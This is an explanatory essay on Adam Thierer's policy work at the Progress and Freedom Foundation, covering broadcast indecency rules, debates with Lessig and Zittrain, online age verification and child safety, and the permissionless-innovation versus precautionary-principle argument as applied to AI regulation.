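# Adam Thierer at the Progress and Freedom Foundation and the origins of "permissionless innovation"

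## What was the Progress and Freedom Foundation, and what did Adam Thierer argue there about media and the internet?

Adam Thierer is an American policy analyst who writes about the regulation of media and technology. He is a leading advocate of "permissionless innovation", the principle that the law should allow new technologies and business models by default and deal with problems as they appear. Much of the thinking in his 2014 book of that name goes back to his five years at the Progress and Freedom Foundation (PFF), a Washington think tank that operated from 1993 to 2010 and studied what digital technology meant for public policy.

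### PFF and its programme

Jeffrey Eisenach, an economist and close associate of the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, headed PFF in the 1990s. The foundation stood for limited government, free markets, property rights and "individual sovereignty", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Progress and Freedom Foundation Closes Shop* (2010). Every year it brought policymakers and technology thinkers together at its Aspen Summit conference.

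The foundation's early manifesto, *Cyberspace and the American Dream* (Dyson, Gilder and colleagues, 1994), appeared in August 1994. It divided economic history into waves, a scheme that one of its four authors, the futurist Alvin Toffler, had made famous. First Wave economies ran on land and farm labour, Second Wave economies on mass labour organised around machines, and the coming Third Wave economy would run on knowledge. The manifesto argued that cheap information technology would make variety affordable, so the large standardised institutions of the industrial age, including government bureaucracies, would lose their reason to exist. It therefore called for liberation from "Second Wave rules, regulations, taxes and laws" (quoted in Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet). Thierer later made the same kind of argument about broadcasting, that rules written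 for a vanished technology should be abolished.

PFF was less hostile to government on intellectual property. It supported software patents and digital rights management (DRM), technical locks that stop people copying music or films, and it was sceptical of the Free Culture movement, which wanted looser copyright. Its support for patents fits poorly with a philosophy of default freedom, since a patent lets its holder stop others from using an invention without permission. Libertarians disagreed among themselves on the issue. When PFF closed, *PFF Closes Its Doors*, a post on the blog of C4SIF, a group opposed to patents and copyright, called the foundation insufficiently radical or principled, though "generally pushing in the right direction".

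Thierer's connection with PFF went back nearly to its start. He co-wrote its first major book, *The Telecom Revolution*, in 1995, according to Benton's *Thierer Named PFF President*. He also worked at the Adam Smith Institute in London, the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank where he directed telecommunications studies. In 2005 he joined PFF as a senior fellow and director of its Center for Digital Media Freedom. He still held those titles in May 2009, according to the biography published with a debate in Cato Unbound, the Cato Institute's online magazine. That autumn he succeeded Ken Ferree as president. Technology Liberation Front's *Congratulations Adam Thierer* (2009), a post on the group blog that he had been the main force in creating, announced the appointment on 16 October. He was president for less than a year, so he wrote his main papers on broadcasting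 and internet governance as a senior fellow.

### One free-speech standard for all media

In the United States, the legal risk of using a swear word depends on the medium. Newspapers and websites have the full protection of the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech. Broadcast radio and television have less, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can fine a station for "indecent" material that would be lawful in print. Cable and satellite channels fall somewhere between. In June 2006 a new law raised the maximum indecency fine tenfold, to $325,000 per violation. Thierer began his 2007 law review article, *Why Regulate Broadcasting*, with that law. Thierer (2009) returned to the subject in *FCC v. Fox and the Future of the First Amendment*, while the Supreme Court was considering a case about "fleeting expletives" on live television. He urged the Court to use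 the case to overturn the whole system of different rules for different media.

The Court had given two main grounds for it, scarcity and pervasiveness. In *Red Lion* (1969), the justices reasoned that far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so the government could license a few of them and attach conditions. In *Pacifica* (1978), a case about a radio broadcast of "seven dirty words", the Court held that broadcasting enters the home uninvited, that listeners who tune in midway miss any warning, and that children can hear it too easily.

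Thierer made two arguments against the idea that scarce spectrum justified regulating broadcasters. The first was that coal, timber and oil are also scarce, yet nobody concludes that the government should license their owners' speech. Prices normally decide who gets a scarce good, but the government gave spectrum licences away, and demand for something valuable will always exceed supply when it is free. Following the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, Thierer concluded that licensing had caused the scarcity it was supposed to manage. His second argument was that if scarcity justified regulation, the FCC should have been regulating the press, because daily newspapers had become scarcer than television stations. Between 1970 and 2005, the number of stations rose from 875 to 1,750, while the number of newspapers fell from 1,748 to 1,452.

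Defenders of the system fell back on the argument that the airwaves belong to the public, so a licensee must accept the public's terms. Thierer answered that drivers and doctors also need licences and lose no speech rights by getting them. The comparison is weak because a broadcast licence, unlike a driver's licence, excludes everyone else from using what it covers, and that exclusion was the point of *Red Lion*. He made a better argument when he observed that most stations had been sold at least once at market prices. Their present owners had paid for their frequencies, though the money went to the previous owners and not to the public.

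Thierer replied to the pervasiveness argument that parents choose to buy a television, and that by 2009 they had ways of controlling it that did not exist in 1978: the V-chip, which blocks programmes by their rating, locks on cable and satellite boxes (86% of American households subscribed to one or the other), and video recorders that let a family build its own library. He relied on *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group*, a 2000 Supreme Court decision that struck down a restriction on sexually explicit cable channels because households could ask for the channels to be blocked. The Court held that the government may not ban speech where blocking at the listener's end is feasible and effective, and that judges should not presume that informed parents will fail to act. Thierer wanted the same test for broadcasting, with a "household standard" set by each family replacing the "community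 standard" set by regulators. He admitted that the tools worked less well for over-the-air radio.

Convergence, the movement of the same content across many kinds of device, connected the two replies. In March 2006 the WB network cut several scenes from a new drama for fear of FCC fines, but put the uncut episode on its website before the edited one aired. Fining the broadcast version would not have protected children with internet access. Thierer also wanted to prevent some legislators from resolving the inconsistency by extending indecency rules to cable and satellite. The pervasiveness argument had no obvious limit, since by then every medium was pervasive.

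Gregory Garre, the government's lawyer in the *Fox* case, drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He told the justices that there was more reason to keep broadcast television as a safe zone because adults could now find indecent programming on cable and online. Thierer objected that broadcasters could then never escape regulation, since the law had restricted them for being dominant and would now restrict them because they no longer were. This is a fair complaint about shifting rationales, but it does not show that a safe zone is useless to parents who never set up a V-chip. On that question, Thierer's argument depends on how many families use parental controls.

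The courts never settled the First Amendment question. In April 2009 the Supreme Court avoided it, as Thierer had warned it might, and ruled five to four that the FCC had explained its change of policy well enough to satisfy administrative law. An appeals court then struck down the indecency policy as unconstitutionally vague in 2010. In June 2012 the Supreme Court set aside the FCC's decisions against Fox and ABC because the agency had not given the broadcasters fair notice of the new rule. The broadcasters won, but the Court did not overturn *Red Lion* or *Pacifica*. Justices Clarence Thomas, in 2009, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in 2012, wrote separately that the precedents deserved another look.

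Thierer used the same evidence of abundance in the debate over federal media ownership rules, which limited how many stations one company could own and whether it could own a newspaper in the same city. He counted these limits among the burdens that broadcasters carried and their newer rivals mostly did not. PFF published his book on the subject, *Media Myths*, in 2005. If the caps exist to stop a few owners from controlling what the public hears, then the spread of cable channels, websites and blogs weakens the reason for them. But the number of outlets is weaker evidence here than in the speech cases, because one company can own many outlets and the caps are meant to protect the number of independent owners.

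### "Code failures" and the quarrel with Lessig and Zittrain

In the summer of 2009 Thierer and his PFF colleague Berin Szoka published an outline of what they called cyber-libertarianism. Thierer and Szoka (2009) defined internet freedom as freedom from state action and did not distinguish freedom of speech from freedom of trade. They again applied the household standard to child safety. They favored user tools and industry self-regulation to protect privacy, and relied on new competitors to deal with monopoly. They described "open access" rules for network operators as a form of "infrastructure socialism", and included net neutrality (the principle that an operator should treat all traffic alike) among those rules. They took no side on copyright, reporting only that cyber-libertarians were deeply divided over it.

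Thierer and Szoka accepted that a company's design decisions can harm its users, and they called such cases "code failure", by analogy with market failure. They argued that competitors, critics and annoyed customers usually correct bad code faster than a regulator can, and without writing one design into law. They also wanted the law to stay neutral between open systems such as Wikipedia and closed commercial ones, so that each could find its audience.

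The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had put the contrary view in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). For the book's tenth anniversary, Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2009) brought Lessig and Thierer together with the journalist Declan McCullagh and Jonathan Zittrain, another scholar of internet law. Lessig's premise was that law is only one of the things that regulate people. Social norms, markets and the architecture of the places where people act also regulate them, and online that architecture is software. Companies build tools to identify and track customers for ordinary commercial reasons. Governments can then use those tools, so liberty can shrink before any legislature has voted to restrict it. Lessig pointed to a French court that ordered Yahoo to filter its auctions by the user's location, on the ground that commercial software could now work out where the user was.

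Zittrain worried about closed platforms such as the iPhone, the Kindle and Facebook, whose makers decided what software would run on them. People were moving to these platforms partly for safety, because the open internet was full of malicious code, and leaving would become harder as their data and friendships accumulated there. Governments could then demand surveillance or censorship from a handful of companies, which would be far more effective than trying to control the more open network that came before. He added that experts' ability to escape would be little comfort if everyone else stayed.

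Thierer replied that the predictions had failed. Lessig had feared AOL, whose closed service then collapsed. He had expected copy protection to give publishers more control than the law did, but piracy was rampant. Digital identity certificates had not spread, and anonymity remained normal. Nobody was forced to buy an iPhone, and Thierer saw healthy competition in the billion downloads its users had made in nine months from a choice of 35,000 applications. He argued that users can abandon bad code, while a bad law binds everyone until the legislature repeals it. In a second essay, "Our Conflict of Cyber-Visions", he agreed that officials might commandeer private data. He wanted Congress to tighten the limits on government access to data. He also wanted it to preserve Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from most liability for what their users post, because a company that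 fears liability is easier to bully.

Lessig gave some ground on the forecasts. He admitted he had been wrong about certificates, but said that cookies, location software and the inspection of traffic had done the same job. Thierer offers no good answer to that in the Cato Unbound exchange. Lessig also credited the failure of his darker predictions partly to the activists who had fought copy protection and surveillance for a decade. Thierer's own list of what corrects bad code includes public pressure and press scrutiny as well as competition, so the two men were closer on this than their tone suggests. The app store figures are weaker evidence than Thierer thought. They show that customers liked a closed platform, which Zittrain, who owned an iPhone and said he loved it, had never denied. He was asking what happens after customers have settled in.

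Lessig quoted Thierer's statement that voluntary responses deal with code failures better than governments do, and said he completely agreed. He asked only whether he had to believe it *always*, or whether a strong presumption was enough. His counterexample was spam. Because there was no good law against it, network operators had put up crude filters and blacklists that also blocked legitimate mail, so the absence of law had produced bad code. Thierer had already allowed that legal sanctions must "occasionally" follow when a company does something egregious. Both men therefore held a presumption against regulation, but they differed on the evidence needed to overcome it. Lessig thought such differences should be argued case by case, while Thierer saw a clash between individualism and "cyber-collectivism", a label that Lessig called red-baiting.

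### Who paid for PFF, and how it closed

Companies with a stake in these questions paid for much of PFF's work. Common Cause's *Wolves in Sheep’s Clothing* (2006), a watchdog group's report on telecom lobbying, put the foundation's budget at $3 million a year and listed donors including AT&T, Verizon, Comcast, Time Warner, Microsoft, Clear Channel and Viacom. It noted that PFF staff had recently sided with the cable industry on pricing and the telecom industry on net neutrality, and concluded that the companies "seem to be getting what they pay for". It also credited PFF with publishing its donors' names, though not the amounts they gave. PFF's spokeswoman, Amy Smorodin, replied in TVWeek's *Industry Think Tank Rejects Common Cause Allegations* (2006) that Google, which supported net neutrality rules, was also a donor, and that most issues had a PFF funder on each side.

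PFF's conclusions overlapped with its donors' interests, including in Thierer's work on speech. Viacom, a donor, had owned CBS, one of the networks fighting the FCC over indecency. The donor list gives names but no amounts, so it can't show whether the money shaped PFF's conclusions or companies gave because PFF already agreed with them. Thierer came to PFF from another free-market institute and kept the same general outlook after he left. Readers can check the station counts and court decisions he cited, regardless of who funded the article. His arguments warrant more caution where he chose the examples, as in his claim that markets usually repair bad code quickly, which he supported with anecdotes but no systematic count.

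The foundation closed in 2010 because its donors did not give enough. "We can't be a think tank without somebody paying the bills," Thierer told the trade journalist John Eggerton on 30 September, his last day in the office. Eggerton's *Progress and Freedom Foundation Closes Doors* reports that the staff had recently shrunk to six, and that the others had resigned or lost their jobs over the previous couple of weeks. Broadband Breakfast dates the shutdown to 1 October. Thierer moved to the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, to write about free speech, privacy and online commerce, Eggerton reported in *Thierer Joins George Mason Mercatus Center*. He stayed for twelve years, according to *Adam Thierer*, a profile published by the R Street Institute, the think tank he joined in 2022.

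## Why did online child safety matter so much to his thinking?

Child safety was the hardest test of Thierer's belief that families should make the choices regulators wanted to make for them. Courts allow governments more room to restrict speech when children are at stake, and few politicians will vote against a bill that promises to protect them. In a 2012 post on Technology Liberation Front, Thierer recalled spending almost all his time between late 2006 and mid-2007 on age verification, a proposed legal requirement that social networks establish how old their users are. While opposing it, he settled into a way of arguing in which he asked how large the danger was, whether the rule would reduce it, what burdens it would place on everyone else, and whether teaching, tools and policing would work better.

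### MySpace and the attorneys general

MySpace, the most popular American social network of the mid-2000s, let teenagers publish profiles and exchange messages with strangers. Parents and politicians feared that sexual predators would find victims there, and NBC's *To Catch a Predator*, which filmed men arriving to meet decoys who posed as children online, added to the fear. The Deleting Online Predators Act (H.R. 5319) would have made schools and libraries that took federal internet subsidies block minors' access to social networks and chat rooms. The House passed it with 410 votes in July 2006, but the Senate did not.

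State attorneys general wanted the networks to verify users' ages so that sites could keep young children out and keep adults away from teenagers. They threatened to sue networks that did not, and legislators introduced bills in Connecticut, Georgia and North Carolina. Richard Blumenthal, Connecticut's attorney general, liked to say that a country able to put a man on the moon could make the internet safe. Thierer replied on Technology Liberation Front that the moon landing had taken a decade and a vast budget, and had not required Americans to give up their anonymity.

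In July 2007 MySpace disclosed that it had removed 29,000 registered sex offenders from its network, which strengthened the position of the attorneys general, according to Ad Age's *Age-Verification Crackdown Looms for Social Media* (2007). Six months later the company made a deal with 49 attorneys general. According to ABC News' *MySpace* (2008), it hoped to head off legislation by agreeing to a task force that would study age verification.

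### The case against age checks

In March 2007, Thierer published *Social Networking and Age Verification*, a 35-page paper that began with the difficulty of defining "social networking sites." Most websites already let users interact in some way, so a law covering such sites could reach much of the web.

Verifying minors is harder than verifying adults. A company can check an adult's name and address against public records, but few such records exist for a fourteen-year-old. Laws restrict access to school files and similar documents, and most parents want those restrictions. A site could ask for identity papers instead, but children can forge them, and checking them against official files would require a central database, which someone would have to run and protect. If a site asks parents or schools to vouch for a child, it must then verify the parent or the school.

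Thierer's remaining objections concerned what would happen if a state imposed the rule anyway. Everyone who used a covered site, including adults with good reasons to stay anonymous, would have to hand over personal information. Some children would borrow a parent's details, and others would move to offshore sites beyond the reach of American law. In Technology Liberation Front's *New PFF Study on Age Verification for Social Networking Sites* (2007), Thierer also warned that parents who believed a site had screened its users might stop paying attention. He instead recommended a "3-E" solution of empowering parents with technical tools, educating children about risks, and enforcing the criminal law against actual predators.

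Three days after the paper came out, a federal court struck down the Child Online Protection Act (COPA), a 1998 law that would have required age checks for material "harmful to minors". The court supported Thierer's view of the technology, finding no evidence of any product that could reliably establish an internet user's age.

The arguments about privacy and records were strong in 2007. The argument about false security is a prediction about how parents behave, and only evidence about parents could confirm it. Thierer also observed that no technological control is foolproof, which is equally true of the filters he recommended. But a bad filter inconveniences only the family that chose it, while a bad age check burdens every user of the site.

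### What the Harvard task force found

MySpace and the attorneys general had agreed on the Internet Safety Technical Task Force, which worked through 2008 under Harvard's Berkman Center. Thierer sat on it for PFF. Its 29 members included MySpace, Facebook and Google, several child-safety charities, and companies that sold identity checks. AT&T, Comcast, Microsoft, Verizon and Viacom, all named as PFF donors two years earlier, were also members.

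Its research board reviewed hundreds of studies and gave most weight to recent American surveys with representative samples. In *Online Threats to Youth*, the draft of that review, Schrock and boyd (2008) challenged the most quoted statistic in the debate, that one in five or one in seven minors had received a sexual solicitation online. The surveys behind it counted flirting and sexual harassment as solicitation. Other minors sent 43 to 63% of the messages, and recipients knew the sender to be over 25 in only 1 to 9% of cases. Reports of sexual offences against children fell by 53% between 1992 and 2006, as internet use spread. That decline is hard to reconcile with a large new wave of abuse, though it doesn't prove that the internet is harmless.

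The Internet Safety Technical Task Force's final report, *Enhancing Child Safety and Online Technologies* (2008), concluded that bullying and harassment, mostly by other young people, were the most frequent threats. The minors most at risk often had difficulties elsewhere in their lives, and their family circumstances predicted danger better than the sites they used did. A separate board of technologists examined 40 products and expressed "cautious optimism", though almost all the products raised privacy or security problems. The task force advised the attorneys general not to endorse any single technology.

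It also explained why age checks that work for online shopping might fail on sites for teenagers. An adult buying wine wants to prove his age, and the courier can check it again at the door, but a predator trying to enter a site for teenagers does not want to identify himself. Verification also would not stop a bully who is the right age for the site.

Thierer welcomed all this, but he sometimes overstated the report's findings. In Technology Liberation Front's *Internet Safety Technical Task Force Releases Final Report* (2009), he wrote that the researchers had "conclusively proved" that the main problem was harassment by peers, not predation by adults. The report itself described solicitation between minors as understudied and called for more research on sex offenders' use of social networks. It also noted that much of the research on police cases predated those networks.

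Blumenthal called the research "outdated or inadequate" in the Connecticut Attorney General's Office's *CT Attorney General Calls Social Networking Report "Step Forward"* (2009). MySpace had by then removed more than 50,000 profiles of convicted offenders, and he thought countless others might be using false names. He also objected that the report listed 40 technologies without a plan for using them. According to Collier's *AG says ISTTF 'creates false sense of security'* (2009), Henry McMaster, South Carolina's attorney general, withdrew from the attorneys general's group because he thought the report played down the danger.

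Nancy Willard, an online-safety educator, answered with newer data from four years of press releases by Pennsylvania's Child Predator Unit. Thierer described her results in Technology Liberation Front's *Nancy Willard Puts Social Networking Risks in Context* (2009). Only eight incidents involved a real teenager whom an offender had met online. Another 166 arrests came from stings in which an agent posed as a child, and 144 of those took place in chat rooms. The unit had kept decoy profiles on MySpace for more than two years, but apparently no successful sting began there.

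This is better evidence than the count of deleted profiles, which shows that offenders had accounts but not what they did with them. But arrests reflect where police look and what victims report, and Pennsylvania is only one state. Willard's data make it unlikely that MySpace was the main place where offenders found victims, but they don't show how many children were in trouble without anyone knowing.

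Thierer later cited a far smaller number, a 0.00007% chance in any year that a stranger will kidnap and kill an American child. The arithmetic is right, since about 50 such deaths a year among 70 million children works out to one child in 1.4 million, or about one in 78,000 over an eighteen-year childhood. The figure is useful against exaggerated fears that strangers online will murder children. But it has little bearing on most of what a law about social networks might try to prevent, because it leaves out online solicitation, abuse by people the child knows, any effect of social media on mental health, and bullying, which his own task force ranked first.

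### COPPA and the consent of parents

By 2009 few people still argued for verifying every minor directly, and some legislators turned to parental consent. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 requires commercial websites to obtain "verifiable parental consent" before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It applies to sites directed at children and to sites whose operators actually know a user is that young. Bills in several states would have extended the requirement to everyone under 18. Those in North Carolina and Georgia had failed, and others were pending in Illinois and New Jersey.

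In *COPPA 2.0*, Szoka and Thierer (2009) argued that this small change of age would bring back the mandate the attorneys general had failed to get. A site for eight-year-olds can assume that its visitors are children, but sixteen-year-olds use the same sites as adults, so the operator would have to check everyone to find out who needs a parent's permission. It would then have to verify that the adult giving permission is the parent, which no record reliably shows. A privacy law would thus make sites collect more personal data, probably including credit card numbers. Adults could no longer speak anonymously, a burden similar to the one that had helped defeat COPA. Large companies could absorb the expense more easily than new ones, so the rule might also protect MySpace and Facebook from competitors.

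Their reasoning works best against bills like the one in Illinois, which covered any social network with certain features. New Jersey's bill covered only sites directed at adolescents and would have affected fewer adults, although someone would still have had to decide which sites those were. Keeping COPPA within its original limits also left a gap in the existing law. The legal news service Out-Law reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, had found that younger children were moving to general-audience sites where they could lie about their age, and that it saw a need for age-verification technology.

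### Tools, household rules and their limits

To support his alternative, Thierer needed evidence that parents had something better to use. He had already assumed they did when he argued against broadcast censorship. In June 2007 he published a book-length catalogue, *Parental Controls and Online Child Protection*, which covered television, music players, mobile phones, game consoles, the internet and social networks, according to Technology Liberation Front's *New Book on Parental Controls & Online Child Protection* (2007). He kept revising it, and when he announced version 4.0 in July 2009, he claimed that parents had never had so many ways to decide what their children saw.

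Some of the tools are filters, which block material using a blacklist of forbidden sites, a whitelist of approved ones, or software that scans each page for particular words. Monitoring programs record the sites a child visits or the messages he sends, and other programs limit time online. Ratings describe what a film or game contains for parents, and filters sometimes use them too. Thierer treated these as layers to combine with household rules and conversation, since any one of them would miss something. He came to call this approach "educate and empower".

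The Online Safety and Technology Working Group, which Congress created in 2008, endorsed much the same approach. Thierer chaired its subcommittee on parental controls. The group invited experts to public meetings and gathered its members' views. Its report, *Youth Safety on a Living Internet* (2010), advised the government to avoid rigid technological mandates. It borrowed an analogy from a 2002 National Research Council report: a fence around a swimming pool is useful, but it cannot replace teaching children to swim.

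The group did not test whether the tools worked. It lacked the money, and the Paperwork Reduction Act, which restricts federal surveys, limited the data it could collect. More than half of its 30 non-government members came from technology, telecom and entertainment companies or their trade bodies. One of its two chairs had been chief security officer of News Corporation, MySpace's owner. Such a panel was unlikely to ask for mandates, though it openly acknowledged the tools' faults in its report. Filters blocked too much or too little, competing products confused parents, and most software could only allow or forbid a social network as a whole, and older children knew how to get round it.

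It also repeated a warning from the Harvard report that filters at home cannot protect minors who live in unsafe households or whose parents take no interest. This is a serious problem for educate-and-empower, because those are often the children in most danger. NetFamilyNews, a child-safety site, reported that Thierer was puzzled by parents who asked for better controls and then did not use them. In a later Forbes column, he cited a survey in which 87% of parents knew of at least one control and 96% had talked to their children about behaviour online. He took this as a sign that parents were relying mainly on conversation. The 87% figure measured awareness rather than use, however, and *Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?*, a review of 40 studies, found that use depended partly on parents' digital skills and involvement.

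### Age checks in 2026

In Technology Liberation Front's *Online Safety and Technology Working Group (OSTWG) Final Report Released* (2010), Thierer complained that legislators had wasted fifteen years on child-safety laws that were "so clearly unconstitutional". That judgement now looks too confident, because in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify their visitors' ages. Vance (2026) summarised the holding as allowing states to demand proof of age for material that is obscene for minors, with judges reviewing such laws under "intermediate scrutiny". That test asks whether a law serves an important public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. It does not require the least restrictive method, so the existence of parental filters no longer defeats the law by itself. Liu and Scheffler (2026)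 put the number of states with such laws at 25.

The ruling does not settle the MySpace question. The Texas law covers material that minors have no constitutional right to see, but teenagers may lawfully read and write most of what people post on a social network. States have begun to pass laws on social networks too, and Liu and Scheffler used a Tennessee act on children's use of social media as a case study.

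Australia has gone further, and since December 2025 has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. A government-funded trial had tested technology from 48 providers and concluded that age checks could work "privately, efficiently and effectively", according to Biometric Update's *Takeaways from the final report on Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial*. Some of that technology removes an obstacle Thierer described in 2007, because software that estimates age from a photograph of a face needs no birth certificate or school record. But its errors matter most near the legal limit, where a child of 15 looks much like one of 16. Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification, estimation* noted that the trial's report acknowledged difficulties at the 13-and-over threshold. The Free Speech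 Union of Australia, an advocacy group, disputed the trial's research ethics and its treatment of age estimation, and called for the report's retraction.

Results outside the laboratory are less encouraging, though the evidence is still thin. Techdirt, a technology site hostile to age checks, wrote in 2026 that a huge share of Australian children had learned to get round them. Britain has required checks for several kinds of harmful content since July 2025, and Public Knowledge's *Weighing in on the Age Verification Debate* described platforms struggling to implement them. The same article described how hackers obtained identity documents that the Tea app had collected to check that its users were women. No law had required Tea to collect them, but Thierer had predicted this kind of harm from mandatory checks. *AGEWS Report* (Nottingham and Thomson, 2026) recorded that when internet engineers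 met to discuss the technology, many agreed that the difficulty lay in making checks accurate and private without building something that governments could reuse for censorship.

Supporters of age verification argue that the alternatives have failed. *Age Verification*, a 2025 paper from the Heritage Foundation, where Thierer once worked, said that filters and self-declared ages do not keep children off pornography sites or social networks. It called for federal legislation and described age verification as the only consistent solution. Thierer had shown no sign of moving toward this view when he last returned to the subject at length, with a Mercatus colleague. In *Tech Policy, Unintended Consequences & the Failure of Good Intentions*, O'Sullivan and Thierer (2019) called it close to an "iron law" that technology rules written to solve one problem create others.

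## Does the argument hold, and does it carry over to AI?

### Weaker forms of precaution

Thierer's 2014 book, *Permissionless Innovation*, argues that the law should allow new technologies by default and deal with problems as they appear. It opposes the precautionary principle, the idea that the law may restrain an activity before anyone has proved it harmful. That principle has weaker and stronger versions, and the book attacks the strong one, under which innovators must prove safety before release. Few philosophers who defend precaution defend that version. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version forbids every option, because regulating a technology and allowing it both carry risks. This argument supports Thierer, but Sunstein did not conclude that the law should always wait for harm. He proposed an "anti-catastrophe principle" for cases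 where the worst outcome is terrible and nobody can put a reliable probability on it.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner was more exact about when such caution is rational. In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), he took from John Rawls the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and restricted it to a narrow class of decisions. The people deciding must lack reliable probabilities, care little about any gain beyond what the safe option gives them, and face alternatives that could end in disaster. The disaster must also be realistic, not merely imagined. Gardiner's principle would clearly not block a new photo-sharing service.

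Thierer's best reply is that some people do propose the strong version. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, pointed to legal scholars who want "unlawfulness by default" for AI, so that developers would have to show a product was harmless before deploying it. But this reply does not apply to a rule that requires a safety test before release and lets the product go ahead unless the test finds something serious, because such a rule does not ask anyone to prove that nothing can go wrong.

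### Whose permission?

PFF opposed making companies get permission from regulators, but it supported patents and copy protection. A copyright owner who refuses a licence can stop a new company just as an agency can.

The conflict became public in June 2014, when the Supreme Court ruled against Aereo, a company that streamed broadcast television to subscribers without paying the broadcasters. Its chief executive, Chet Kanojia, asked whether the country was moving towards "a permission-based system for technology innovation". The next day, the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne argued in *Permissionless innovation does not mean "no contracts required"* (2014) that the phrase should refer only to permission from government. Nobody objects to needing a landlord's permission to rent a room, he wrote, and licences for creative work are no different, since they let creators earn money when others build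 on their work.

The distinction works well for ordinary contracts. It works less well for copyright, because Congress decides how long the right lasts and what it covers, and each extension stops people from doing something they could previously do without asking. Copying a work also doesn't keep others from using the original, the way occupying a room keeps out other tenants. Someone who believes in default freedom needs a separate argument for this restriction, such as the need to reward authors. Thierer and Szoka avoided the problem in 2009 by taking no side on copyright. Manne conceded that some government permission requirements might do more good than harm, and that permission from a true monopolist might be a problem. That leaves him judging permissions by their harms and benefits, as a moderate regulator would.

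### Technologies that turned out badly

Thierer draws on cases such as the camera, which alarmed people at first and then became ordinary, to show that people adapt to new technologies. Asbestos and leaded petrol would have suggested a different lesson. British factory inspectors described the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last kind in use until 1999. The cancers it causes usually appear decades after exposure, so workers breathing the dust had no warning to adapt to.

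Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. The next year several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning, and the manufacturer suspended sales while a committee appointed by the Surgeon General investigated. The committee found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further study. Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading medical researcher, argued for decades that sales should continue until someone proved harm to the public, a position close to permissionless innovation. The United States did not ban the fuel for road vehicles until 1996.

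Thierer could fairly answer that officials had looked at leaded petrol early and let it through, so a duty to seek approval might have changed nothing. Too much caution also harms people, though they are harder to count. In the 2023 study he cited the engineer J. Storrs Hall's claim that regulation "clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. Each side can pick its examples, and neither has a representative sample. But in the bad cases, unlike the camera's, the harm was slow and hard to see, and much of it fell on people who had never chosen the product. Adaptation depends on feedback, so Thierer's confidence is best justified where harm appears quickly and those affected can trace its source.

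### When remedies come too late

Thierer wants the law to rely mainly on remedies applied after harm occurs, such as lawsuits and enforcement. In *Permissionless Innovation or Precautionary Principle*, a reply to an article by Thierer and Adam Marcus, Konschuh tested this approach on 3D-printed guns. Most firearms rules govern sale and distribution, so they don't cover someone who prints a gun at home, and new rules take time to pass. Konschuh added that a massacre with printed guns might provoke the harsh regulation of 3D printing that Thierer and Marcus wanted to prevent.

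Lawsuits can also fail because the defendant runs out of money. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the claims against it. The economist Steven Shavell showed in the 1980s that this weakens deterrence, because a company that cannot lose more than it owns has too little reason to prevent a larger harm. If the damage is spread thinly over millions of people, few of them will sue, and it can be hard to prove who caused the harm. A child who breathed leaded exhaust fumes in 1965, for example, could hardly prove which refinery's lead had hurt her.

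Thierer answers that the existing remedies are broader than critics suppose. *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”*, which he gave to a House subcommittee in May 2025, lists several, including consumer protection, civil rights law, product recalls and liability for defective products. He is right about most everyday harms. A lender whose software discriminates is already breaking the law, and a recall can stop further damage before any court has ruled. But none of these remedies can reverse a permanent loss or make a company pay more than it has.

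### An invented example

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the worst case. Suppose that a product yields a gain of 10 with probability 0.99 and a loss of 100 with probability 0.01. These numbers are invented. Releasing it is worth 9.9 − 1 = 8.9 on average. A safety test costs 2 and halves the chance of the loss, without reducing the expected gain of 9.9. Testing first is then worth 9.9 − 0.5 − 2 = 7.4, so the test is a waste of money. The answer changes as the possible loss grows:

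| Possible loss | Release at once | Test, then release | Do not release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.9 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −0.1 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −90.1 | −42.1 | 0 |

The test is worth running once the possible loss exceeds 400, and above 1,580 even the tested product should stay off the market. Thierer's rule gives the best result in the top row, where a strong precautionary principle would forgo a gain of 8.9, but a terrible result in the bottom row. The right default therefore depends on how large the worst case is and whether anyone can undo it. If the maker can withdraw the product at the first sign of trouble, a possible loss of 10,000 may shrink to 100.

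An economic model published by the National Bureau of Economic Research gives Thierer some support. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* found that if regulators learn about harms from real use, faster adoption is generally better because problems come to light sooner. The case for speed is stronger when society can reverse the adoption.

Arithmetic like this can be abused, since a large enough imaginary loss would justify banning anything. Broughel's guide to AI regulation, *Rules for Robots*, warns against "Pascal's mugging", the philosophers' name for letting a tiny chance of an enormous loss dictate a decision. Gardiner's requirement that the threat be realistic protects against this. The remaining disagreement is about two questions of fact, how likely the disaster is and whether a test would make it less likely.

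### Existential risk and the book's exception

Thierer applied his framework to AI well before he joined the R Street Institute. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell, 2017) contrasted permissionless innovation with the precautionary principle as approaches to AI policy. The question became more pressing in March 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Thierer's study of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, appeared that June.

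Its main opponent is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that humanity cannot handle such risks by trial and error, because one error might be the last. Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He also considered restricting materials and setting up surveillance to catch anyone preparing a catastrophe. Thierer called Bostrom's work the most important on the subject.

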